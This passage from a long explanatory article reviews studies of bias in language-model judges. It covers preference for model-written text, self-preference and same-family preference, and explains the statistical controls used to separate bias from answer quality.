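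Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich also varied the named source. According to *LLM judgement*, a news item from the university, they had four models write statements on 24 controversial topics, such as vaccination mandates, and then evaluate them, making 192,000 assessments in all. The models' judgements were biased only when the instructions named a source. Laurito and colleagues found their effect with no source named, but they gave models a different task, choosing between two descriptions of one product that differed only in their prose.

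### Newer models

The five models in the journal article date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced all of them with much stronger ones. The 89% figure applies to those models, and there's no good reason to assume it also holds for a model acting as judge in late 2026.

A related test on models from 2025 found a much smaller effect. Researchers at Columbia and Yale built a simulated marketplace in which GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as shopping agents, each choosing one of eight products to suit a customer's requirements. MediaCat UK's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds* reports that replacing a product's human-written description with an AI-generated one raised its market share by 2.69% on average. The change usually made little difference, though the article also mentions a toilet paper listing that gained more than 15%.

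This study is not a replication, so its smaller number doesn't show that newer models are less biased. Laurito and colleagues gave their judges two descriptions of one product, so even a very weak preference for one style could decide every choice. A shopping agent with eight different products can also consider how the products differ, and the wording of one description often won't change which product suits the customer best. A model with a consistent but weak preference for model-written prose could easily produce both results. The 2.69% figure is probably the more useful guide for a seller in a real shop, while the 89% figure is more relevant where candidates are hard to tell apart, as they often are near the cut-off of a shortlist.

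## Is it the judge's own text or any model's text that is preferred?

Laurito and colleagues' judges chose the model-written version of a product 78% of the time on average, but that figure combines a general preference for model text with any extra preference each judge has for its own text. The same five models served as writers and judges, so the two preferences can be measured separately.

### How a grid separates the claims

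Suppose models A, B and C each write career summaries for Ines and many other applicants. Each model then compares every model-written summary with the one the applicant wrote. The table shows how often each judge prefers the model's summary, with the results for its own text in bold.

| | A's text | B's text | C's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | **86%** | 70% | 60% |
| Judge B | 75% | **71%** | 55% |
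| Judge C | 70% | 60% | **56%** |

These invented numbers follow a simple formula:

share = average + writer effect + judge effect + own-model premium

On average, the judges choose the model-written summary 65% of the time. Model A writes attractive summaries, which raises the rate by 10 points whichever model is judging, and model C writes weak ones, which lowers it by 10. Judge A chooses model text more often than the other judges do (+5), and judge C chooses it less often (−5). When a judge compares its own summary with a human's, the rate rises by another 6 points, which affects only the bold cells.

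Such a grid is easy to misread. Along the rows, judge A picks its own text 21 points more often than it picks the others' on average, and judge C picks its own 9 points less often, although both have the same premium of 6. Comparing judges down each column removes the effect of writing quality, but not the effect of a judge's general tendency to pick model text. In that comparison, judge A picks A's summaries 13.5 points more often than the other two judges do, and judge C picks C's 1.5 points less often.

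Averaging solves both problems. The bold cells average 71% and the other six average 65%, which gives the correct premium of 6 percentage points. This works because every writer and every judge appears once in the bold cells and twice outside them, so their effects cancel. AI–AI bias raises every cell equally, so it doesn't change the premium.

### The premium in the data of Laurito and colleagues

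Żatuchin applied this formula to the three grids, which contain 21,828 valid choices.

| | Own model's text | Other models' text | Premium in points | p | Premium detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +1.3 | 0.24 | 4.5 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | 0.74 | 4.6 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +5.4 | 0.07 | 8.5 |
| All three | | | +1.9 | 0.14 | 3.4 |

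The p-values come from a permutation test. If judges give their own text no special treatment, it shouldn't matter which judge is matched with which writer. There are 120 ways to match five judges to five writers, and one of them matches every judge with itself. Żatuchin calculated the premium under all 120 and counted how many were at least as large as the premium under the true matching. For products, 29 were, so p = 29/120 = 0.24. For the three grids together, 17 were, so p = 17/120 = 0.14.

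This result is informative only if the experiment could have detected a premium, so Żatuchin simulated grids with a known premium and ran the same test on them. With all three grids combined, the test detected a premium of 3.4 points in 80% of the simulations and one of 5 points in 97%. The 95% interval for the real premium runs from −0.8 to 4.6 points, so these judges may have favoured their own text by two or three points, but almost certainly not by ten. By comparison, they chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did.

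The cells vary about four times as much as chance variation in the choices would predict, and repeated runs of the same cell sometimes gave quite different shares. An analysis that ignored this and treated each choice as separate evidence would have found self-preference, with a pooled premium almost four standard errors above zero. Because of this extra variation, the number of models matters more than the number of choices. Żatuchin estimates that eight models with 200 choices per cell would detect a 5-point premium about as often as five models with 3,000 choices per cell.

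Position bias can also create or hide a premium in a single cell. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position for 72% of its own product descriptions but 26% of the other models', which produced an apparent preference of 19.5 points against its own text. Among the pairs where it made the same choice in both orders, it favoured its own text by 1.9 points. Mixtral showed the opposite pattern, with an apparent preference of 12.1 points for its own text that fell to 0.2 among such pairs.

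The grids provide little evidence about same-family preference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are the only two models from the same developer, and they chose each other's text 2.2 points less often than the formula predicts. One pair is too few to rule out a family effect of ordinary size.

Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares that the question bears on that business. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the analysis but not to dismiss it, because anyone can recompute all the numbers from the counts that Laurito and colleagues published.

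### When the texts disagree about the facts

The same formula gives a larger premium for an earlier experiment. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models a factual question and two short passages, one from Wikipedia and one written by a model. They kept only the questions where the passages led to different answers and just one answer was right. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 wrote the model passages and also answered the questions. Żatuchin analysed the cases in which Wikipedia was right, so answers based on the model-written passage were always wrong.

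The published score runs from −1, for a reader that always follows Wikipedia, to +1, for one that always follows the model. The extra preference for a reader's own text is 0.148, or about 7 percentage points, with a p-value of 1/24 = 0.042, the lowest possible with four models. Readers followed their own passages about 80% of the time, passages by the other model in their family 78% of the time, and passages by unrelated models 70% of the time. Most of the apparent self-preference therefore extends to text by the other model in the family.

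Żatuchin suggests that these readers may be choosing a passage for its answer rather than its style. A model writes a background passage from what it already believes, so it will tend to agree with that passage when it reads it. Product descriptions raise this problem less, because both versions use the same facts.

Tan and colleagues had partly tested this explanation. They asked each model the question without any passages, then kept only the cases where its answer differed from the answers in both passages. Their figures for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B imply that, with this filter, the own-model premium fell from 0.13 to 0.115 in one question set and stayed at 0.11 in the other. Agreement with a remembered answer therefore seems to explain little of the premium, although a model might still find its own passage plausible when it would have answered differently. A bigger worry is that each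 pairing of writer and reader had its own set of questions, which may account for some of the differences between pairings.

### Text from related models

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether model judges prefer answers from their own family. Models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared answers to 194 prompts, producing 9,312 verdicts. No judge scored its own output, so a preference for its family couldn't simply be self-preference. None of the answers were written by humans.

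In this design, each judge divides one point between the two answers in a pair, so it cannot give every model a high score. It is therefore enough to compare how different judges score the same family's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the points from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi's received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges thus gave their own family 7.6 points more than the other judges did. Comparing each judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families would have suggested a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

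The lift was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, and averaged 6.7 over the four families. Controlling for quality with the verdicts of two human annotators didn't reduce the lift, though the annotators had agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled. The true preference could be larger, because Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the judge reversed its verdict when the order changed. This happened in 55.4% of pairs, and counting them as ties dilutes any preference.

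In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues had five models fill in the missing term in 3,800 exam-style medical questions, then had nine models mark the answers right or wrong. Four of the five models that answered accepted their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 points more often than judges from other families accepted the same answers. The fifth, the small Qwen3-4B, accepted its own 4.4 points less often. In five of the six pairings of a judge with another model from its own family, the judge accepted the other model's answers 4.0 to 11.5 points more often than unrelated judges did. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers 6.2 points less often than unrelated judges did.

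These figures are weaker evidence than they look that judges prefer familiar prose. The comparison holds the answer fixed but doesn't subtract a judge's general leniency, so a judge that accepts nearly everything would seem to favour itself, as judge A does when the invented grid is read down the columns. The writers were also told to give only a word or a short technical term, which leaves almost no room for style. A model that mistakes a wrong term for the correct one will write it and later accept it, and a model from the same family with similar training may well make the same mistake. The judges did see a reference answer, but only as guidance.

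*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) controls for both the judge's leniency and the quality of the answers. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers, and three people also rated each answer. The regression predicts a judge's score from the human score, the judge's usual severity and how closely the judge follows human ratings, with separate terms for the judge's own text and for text by other models from the same family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

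The biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, so a bias of this size could change which of them ranks first. The method also assumes that people and judges share other preferences, such as favouring long answers. If they don't, the difference can show up as self-preference in the regression.

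Other tests also find that the preference depends on the judge. Żatuchin cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which eight of 20 judges favoured their own text over text of equal quality and nine disfavoured it. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human annotators and unrelated judges in seven languages. In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a writer from the same model family, the judge favoured that family's text, most clearly on overall quality and naturalness. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge chose its own family's feedback 2.78% less often than the other judges did.

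### How much is left for the judge's own text?

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of self-preference in recent models. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, with their authorship hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

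Every judge has the same set of ranks to assign, so general leniency can't explain the self-preference. The quality of the answer alone can't explain it either, because all the judges ranked the same answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but most of the other judges also ranked that answer first, and its measured self-preference was only 0.97 places. A judge may still detect real merits in its own answer that the others miss. The physicians' review might have settled this, but it was incomplete when the paper appeared.

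Judges also ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues point out that this figure can't isolate same-family preference, because it includes each judge's ranking of its own answer. However, the two published averages can be combined to give a rough split. Let *s* be the lift a judge gives its own answer and *f* the lift it gives its sibling's, both relative to the six judges from other families. The family figure averages the two:

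(s + f) / 2 = 1.27

The own-answer figure compares the judge with seven others, one of which is the sibling and shares some of the bias:

s − f/7 = 1.22

Solving these gives a lift of about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's. The calculation has no margin of error, but the pattern is similar in Tan and colleagues' grid, where readers followed their own passages 80% of the time and their sibling's 78%. Much of what researchers have measured as self-preference may be a preference for models of the same family.

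### Competing with a person or with another model

These findings are compatible with the very small extra preference for a judge's own text in Laurito and colleagues' data, because the studies gave judges different comparisons. When a model's text competes with a person's, AI–AI bias favours only the model's text, which makes a few points of self-preference hard to detect. When two models' texts compete, AI–AI bias favours both and largely cancels out, so self-preference and same-family preference can determine which one the judge chooses.

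For product descriptions, the evidence supports AI–AI bias and allows for only a small extra preference for the judge's own text, at least among models from 2023 and 2024. For comparisons between chatbot answers, the evidence supports the view that many judges, though not all, prefer answers from their own model family, and that some of these judges prefer their own answers somewhat more strongly. Preferences in factual tasks are harder to interpret because related models may share beliefs as well as a style.

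The newer models could differ from the older ones on product descriptions too. Ansari and colleagues found strong preferences in models from 2026, but their study had no human-written answers, so they couldn't compare those preferences with AI–AI bias.

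## Is it bias, or are the preferred texts better?

A model that writes better answers than its rivals should prefer its own when judging. Of the ten judges that Chae and colleagues tested, Kimi K2.6 looked the most self-preferring. It rated its own selections of story elements 1.09 points higher than other models' on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. Such a gap is evidence of bias only if the quality of the texts is also measured independently of the judge.

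To separate bias from real differences in quality, researchers have used answer keys, panels of other models and, as the strictest control, replacing the judge's own answer with an equally wrong one from another model. This last control removes most of the measured self-preference, though a sizeable amount remains in some large models.

### Tasks with an answer key

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks that a program can mark: 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions and a set of short programming exercises. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

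The better a model was at a task, the more often it picked its own answers, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. But the better models were also more accurate judges. When Qwen2.5 72B picked its own solution to a mathematics problem that only one of the two models being compared had solved, it was right about 97% of the time. Chen, Wei and colleagues call it legitimate self-preference when a model picks its own answer and that answer is correct. Most of the strong models' self-preference is of this kind.

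Self-preference is harmful when a model chooses its own answer over a better one, which here means choosing a wrong answer over a right one. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to choose them over right ones. When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5 72B chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time in the knowledge test. Across all pairs, it chose its own answer only 55% and 52% of the time.

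The 86% figure is fragile. It is an unweighted average over the seven opponents, and Qwen's rate was 100% against five of them but 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. A strong model rarely fails a problem that a weak one solves, so the 100% rates probably come from very few cases. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment, they had only 20 wrong answers from Qwen.

Comparing harmful rates between models is also risky because the models fail on different problems. A weak model gets easy problems wrong but may still recognise the right answer, while a strong model fails mostly on hard or misleading problems, where the right answer may be difficult to recognise whoever wrote it.

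### Other models as the yardstick

Most writing has no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of three outside judges (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Their DBG score is the share of pairs in which a judge picks its own answer minus the share in which the outside judges pick that answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 20 judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, and they also started from the concern that raw win rates mix bias with writing ability.

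Comparing two models' choices with those of outside judges can show which model is biased. Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of pairs, and Llama picked its own in 50.0%. These rates add up to more than 100%, so at least one of the models must be favouring itself a little. The outside judges picked Qwen's answers in 54.5% of pairs and Llama's in 45.5%. Measured against their choices, Qwen underrated its own answers by 2.2 points and Llama overrated its own by 4.5.

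Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the DBG score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, and 2.1 for Qwen2.5 14B. But a judge that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time. If its answers deserve to win 8% of the time, its DBG score is 42 (50 minus 8), even though it has no preference. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a model favours its own answers or is just bad at judging.

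The outside judges are also an imperfect standard. On a sample of 100 questions, they agreed with human annotators 74 times, compared with about 54 expected by chance given their overall win rates. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, a panel of older open models matched the consensus of two annotators on only 57% of pairs. If all models share a preference, subtracting the other models' verdicts removes it from the result, so a DBG score can measure self-preference but would miss most of any AI–AI bias.

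Chen, Wang and colleagues tested how much of the bias came from style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" or humorous style. They excluded DeepSeek-V3 from the outside judges for this test. The DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 for Llama 3.1 8B without chatbot training, and from 8.4 to 5.9 for the chatbot version of Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers infer that style causes part of the bias and that content may cause some of the rest.

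Rewriting may also have made the answers more equal in quality, since clumsy answers have more room to improve. The check on the rewritten texts covered meaning but not quality. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that it rose again when they removed the differences in style more completely. So it is unclear how much of the bias would disappear if every text had the same style.

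### One answer and eight judges

The judges in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked them. The study also reports how each judge scored its own answers from 0 to 5, compared with the other judges' scores, and how often it ranked them above a competing answer. The three measures can give completely different results.

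| Judge | Own answer ranked higher than by the others | Own answer scored higher than by the others | Own answer ranked above a competing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 places | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 places | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 places | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 places | +0.64 | 30.2% |

GPT-5.6 Terra gives its own answers low scores but ranks them above nearly all the others, so it probably marks all answers strictly. Qwen 3.5 122B rarely ranks its own answers above competing ones, but it still ranks them higher than the other judges do. Comparing how different judges rank the same answer accounts for both the strictness of the judge and the quality of the answer.

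The bias did not depend on the marking criteria. It was 1.26 places on 100 questions that the judges marked without any. Ansari and colleagues also cite work by Pombal and colleagues that found self-preference even when judges used yes-or-no criteria. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. In 200 simulated patient consultations, judges ranked their own model's conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than the other judges did, depending on how much of the conversation they saw.

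This is good evidence that the judges differ systematically in favour of their own answers, but it doesn't establish who is right. Suppose one model gives more weight to warnings about drug interactions than the other models do. It will include more of them in its own answers and reward them in everyone's, so it will rank its own answers higher than the panel does, even though it applies one standard to all eight. Only the physicians' review, which is unfinished, could show whether that standard is good. Whether or not it is, a competitor's equally good answer will rank lower if it has fewer warnings.

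Chae and colleagues, by contrast, found no general self-preference in their judges. Their first estimate over all ten judges was 0.18 points on the seven-point scale, but it fell to practically zero without two judges that used little of the scale. They also found no significant self-preference in a second analysis, which kept all ten judges and let the preference differ from judge to judge. The two studies may disagree because these judges rated selections of ready-made sentences, whereas the medical answers were in the models' own words.

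### Replacing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg and colleagues separate partiality from incompetence by splitting a judge's bias into two parts. Let accuracy be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is the better one. Unearned credit is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and unrecognised merit is how often it rejects its own answer when that answer is better. Then:

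bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × unrecognised merit

Suppose a judge's answer is the better one in 60 of 100 pairs. The judge picks it in 54 of those 60 pairs (90%) and also in 16 of the 40 pairs in which it is worse (40%). It has picked its own answer 70 times when it should have done so 60 times, so its bias is 0.10:

0.4 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10

Suppose we replace the judge's answer, in the 40 pairs where it was worse, with one from another model that also lost to the same opponent. If the judge picks the replacement 35% of the time, only 0.05 of its 0.40 unearned credit is due to authorship. The other 0.35 is how often the judge picks a worse answer on these questions, whoever wrote it. Its bias would still be 0.08 if it didn't favour its own worse answers at all.

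Roytburg and colleagues ran this test on 37,448 comparisons with 16 models. The table gives the average probability that a judge picked the worse answer.

| Judge and task | Its own worse answer | Another model's worse answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, knowledge questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, knowledge questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
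| Qwen2.5 0.5B, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, knowledge questions | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Qwen2.5 0.5B, which had the very high DBG score, was indeed choosing almost at random. After the correction, Gemma 2 9B's rate falls from 43.5% to an excess of 22.9 percentage points, so about half of the unearned credit it gives its own answers depends on authorship. About half of all the tests (51%) still show a statistically significant preference for the judge's own answer.

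The average of 89.6% that Roytburg and colleagues attribute to uncertainty understates the remaining effect for some judges. It matches a plain average of the percentage reductions across the 50 published tests other than news summaries. In this average, a judge that picks other models' worse answers more often than its own counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets judges that favour themselves. In the 33 tests with a positive difference, the average reduction is about 78%. That figure overstates the remaining effect, because selecting the positive results also selects some that are positive by chance.

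The correction also reverses the conclusion about model size. When Qwen2.5 models compare their own answers to general instructions with Llama 3.1 70B's, the rate at which they pick their own answer when it is worse falls from 49.8% for the 0.5B model to 22.3% for the 32B model. But the part due to authorship rises from nothing to 11.9 points. Larger models make fewer mistakes as judges, but a larger share of those mistakes are in their own favour. This supports the finding of Chen, Wei and colleagues that strong models favour their own answers even when those answers are wrong, though the effect is much smaller than the 86% figure suggests.

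A judge may pick its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake again, in which case it would pick that answer from anyone. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning changed. Averaged over the three tasks with answer keys, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen2.5 72B but rose from 4.4 to 13.5 for Llama 3.3 70B. Repeated mistakes therefore don't explain the remaining preference in these two models.

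The replacements are less convincing for texts without an answer key, because two summaries can both lose to a third without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues replaced GPT-4's summaries with ones by DeepSeek-V3 and two 405-billion-parameter models, all newer than GPT-4. GPT-4 may have preferred the replacements because they were better, in which case the −17.8 points do not show that GPT-4 was free of self-preference.

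### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Judges seem to mark better when they reason before giving a verdict, at least in mathematics, but researchers disagree about whether reasoning also makes them less partial. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared judges that answered at once, judges that first reasoned step by step, and related models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. In mathematics, the harmful self-preference of Qwen2.5 14B was 59.5%, 27.0% and 24.0% respectively, and all five groups of models showed the same downward trend. In the last comparison, however, the model that wrote the answers changed along with the judge.

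Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison of immediate and reasoned verdicts with their own control and found only limited evidence that reasoning helps. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, each judge picked its own wrong answer than another model's, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | Mathematics | Knowledge questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
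| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

The paper describes a rise in self-preference on the knowledge questions when judges used reasoning. The uncorrected rates rose for four of the five judges, but the corrected difference fell for all five. Across the three tasks, the corrected difference fell in 11 of 15 cases, so reasoning looks more helpful in these results than in the paper's summary. The increases in mathematics may partly be noise, because the result for Qwen2.5 14B came from 28 wrong answers without reasoning, compared with 122 with it.

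There is less evidence for open-ended questions. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three models built on Qwen2.5 32B. The ordinary chatbot had a DBG score of 2.6, and the two reasoning models scored 4.8 and 0.6. With only 500 questions, these differences are too small to show that reasoning reduces or increases the bias.

### Corrections to a model's own draft

A model might also show self-preference by resisting corrections to its own text. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested for this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or including a certain word. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction and, for each draft, found a small edit that fixed it. The model that had written the draft accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation. A model from another family,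 which had not written anything, also decided whether to accept it.

Models that had written the drafts rejected 15.3% of the edits, and other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points is the opposite of what self-preference would produce, but its 95% interval, from −12.9 to 2.7, includes zero. Guey and Bougault caution that they could have missed an effect of up to about 13 points. The comparison also depends on which model made the second decision. The rejection rate for models that had written the drafts stayed between 14% and 18% in all four model families, while the rate for other models ranged from 9% to 44%.

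When authors rejected an edit, they pointed to a flaw in it in 38 of 39 cases. One edit added the required name to a limerick but broke its rhyme scheme. The program had checked only that the edit satisfied the instruction without breaking another, so some of these rejections may have been good editing.

This null result fits the pattern that self-preference is weaker when the task leaves little room for taste, but it comes from four mid-tier models. Guey and Bougault avoided the strongest models because they make too few mistakes on such instructions. As models improve, any test that relies on a judge's wrong answers will have the same problem.

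### Texts without a right answer

None of these controls works directly on job applications like those Xu and colleagues studied. There is no correct answer to check a summary of Ines's career against, and a panel of other models may share the bias being tested.

To make the replacement test possible, recruiters could first find cases in which the judge's summary of a career is worse than the applicant's own, and then find another model's summary of the same career that is about equally weak. If the judge picks the other model's summary over the applicant's as often as it picks its own, self-preference doesn't explain the choice. Testing for AI–AI bias would instead require a second human-written summary that the recruiters consider just as weak as the model's.

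Some claims in a summary can also be checked. Chen, Wei and colleagues make this point about persuasive essays, which contain factual claims as well as style. A model-written summary might credit Ines with an accounting qualification that her résumé doesn't mention. A judge that prefers that summary to an accurate one has made a mistake, and an experimenter can count such mistakes without asking anyone which summary reads better.

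## Why would a judge prefer model-written text?

Researchers have proposed four explanations. A judge may find model-written text more predictable, it may recognise its own writing, training may have given all models similar preferences, or someone may have told the judge who wrote the text. These explanations predict different verdicts on the summaries of Ines's career.

| Explanation | Judge A compares its own text with B's | Judge A compares B's text with Ines's |
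|---|---|---|
| Predictable wording | A's wins, by less if B is a related model | B's wins, if A finds B's prose more predictable than hers |
| Self-recognition | A's wins where A recognises it | even |
| Taste learned in training | even, if A and B had similar training | B's wins |
| Labels naming the author | depends on the label | depends on the label |

Several of these causes can act on the same judge. They can also be hard to tell apart, because the training that shapes which texts a model prefers also changes which texts it predicts well.

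### Predictable wording

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, then picking one of the likelier ones. The same probabilities show how predictable an existing text is to the model. Perplexity turns them into a single number:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

N is the number of tokens, and lower perplexity means the text is more predictable. Suppose judge A reads two possible openings for Ines's summary, and each word is one token.

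| Opening | Probability of each word | Average logarithm | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I managed client accounts | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.04 | 2.83 |
| I untangled welders' invoices | 0.5, 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 | −1.90 | 6.69 |

A perplexity of 2.83 means that A's uncertainty at each word is about that of a choice among just under three equally likely words. The second opening gives an employer more information about the job, but a judge that favours low perplexity would choose the first.

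A model's own text is usually predictable to it, because the model wrote it by picking likely tokens. Dietz and colleagues describe judges as in effect "equating textual quality with per-token likelihood". They add that a judge may be biased even when none of the texts compared come from its own model family, because different families learn from overlapping text. For the same reason, B's prose may be more predictable to A than Ines's is, so perplexity could explain AI–AI bias as well as self-preference.

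Wataoka and colleagues tested the idea on their archive of chatbot answers. For each pair of answers, they calculated each one's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the answer was to the judge given the user's question, and grouped the pairs by the difference. They then compared the judge's choices in each group with the human voters' choices. If low perplexity were only a sign of a good answer, judges and voters should favour it equally. Four of the six judges in this test (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Koala 13B and an OpenAssistant model) favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the voters did.

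The researchers also separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. For the same four judges, an answer whose perplexity was lower by a given amount won about as often in both sets. All six judges found their own answers more predictable on average than other models' answers. These four judges therefore seem to favour their own text because it is predictable, and to favour other models' text just as much when it is equally predictable.

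The OpenAssistant model favoured predictable answers, and its own were more predictable to it than others', but it chose its own only about half the time. Its answers may have been bad enough to cancel the advantage of being predictable.

The bigger gap in the evidence is the absence of GPT-4, which had by far the largest bias in the study. Wataoka and colleagues left it out of this analysis because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. They added several Llama models, which also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did. But the archive had no human votes on those models' own answers, so this result doesn't measure their self-preference.

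For GPT-4, Wataoka and colleagues suggest a cause other than a simple preference for likely words. They suggest that an advanced model may reward answers that follow the policies it learned in training. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that as a language model it can't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 both preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

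Perplexity explains less of judges' preferences in later work. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked whether judges prefer English answers only because they find other languages less predictable. Their judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to an exam question, often with one in English and the other in another language. For M-Prometheus-14B, an open multilingual judge model, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring those figures suggests that perplexity accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more inclined to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

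This is weaker evidence against Wataoka and colleagues than it may seem. A right answer can have high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rephrase each answer as the judge usually would, then counted only the tokens that carried the content. They warn that remaining noise could make perplexity look less important than it is. Their method also deliberately removes differences in style, and style may be what makes a judge's own prose predictable to it.

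*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested self-preference more directly. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged them against yes-or-no criteria. In the programming part, each criterion was a test that a computer could run on the program. The researchers counted how often each judge marked a failed test as passed. They divided the rate for the judge's own programs by the average rate for programs from other model families.

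| Judge | Passed its own failing programs | Passed other families' failing programs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely made this mistake with other models' programs. Its own failures were also harder to spot, since strong models tend to fail in less obvious ways. But even on tests that both its own program and a strong rival's had failed, GPT-5 was 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly accept its own program.

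For the nine judges with downloadable weights, Pombal and colleagues split all outputs into quarters by perplexity. If perplexity fully explained the preference, the ratio should be close to 1 within each quarter. In the lowest-perplexity quarter, it was 1.48 for programs (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 for medical answers and 0.94 for a test of following instructions. Few of the judges' own outputs fell in the other quarters, which makes the ratios there unreliable but supports the claim that a model's own text is predictable to it. The ratio of 1.48 suggests that something besides perplexity also makes judges lenient towards their own programs.

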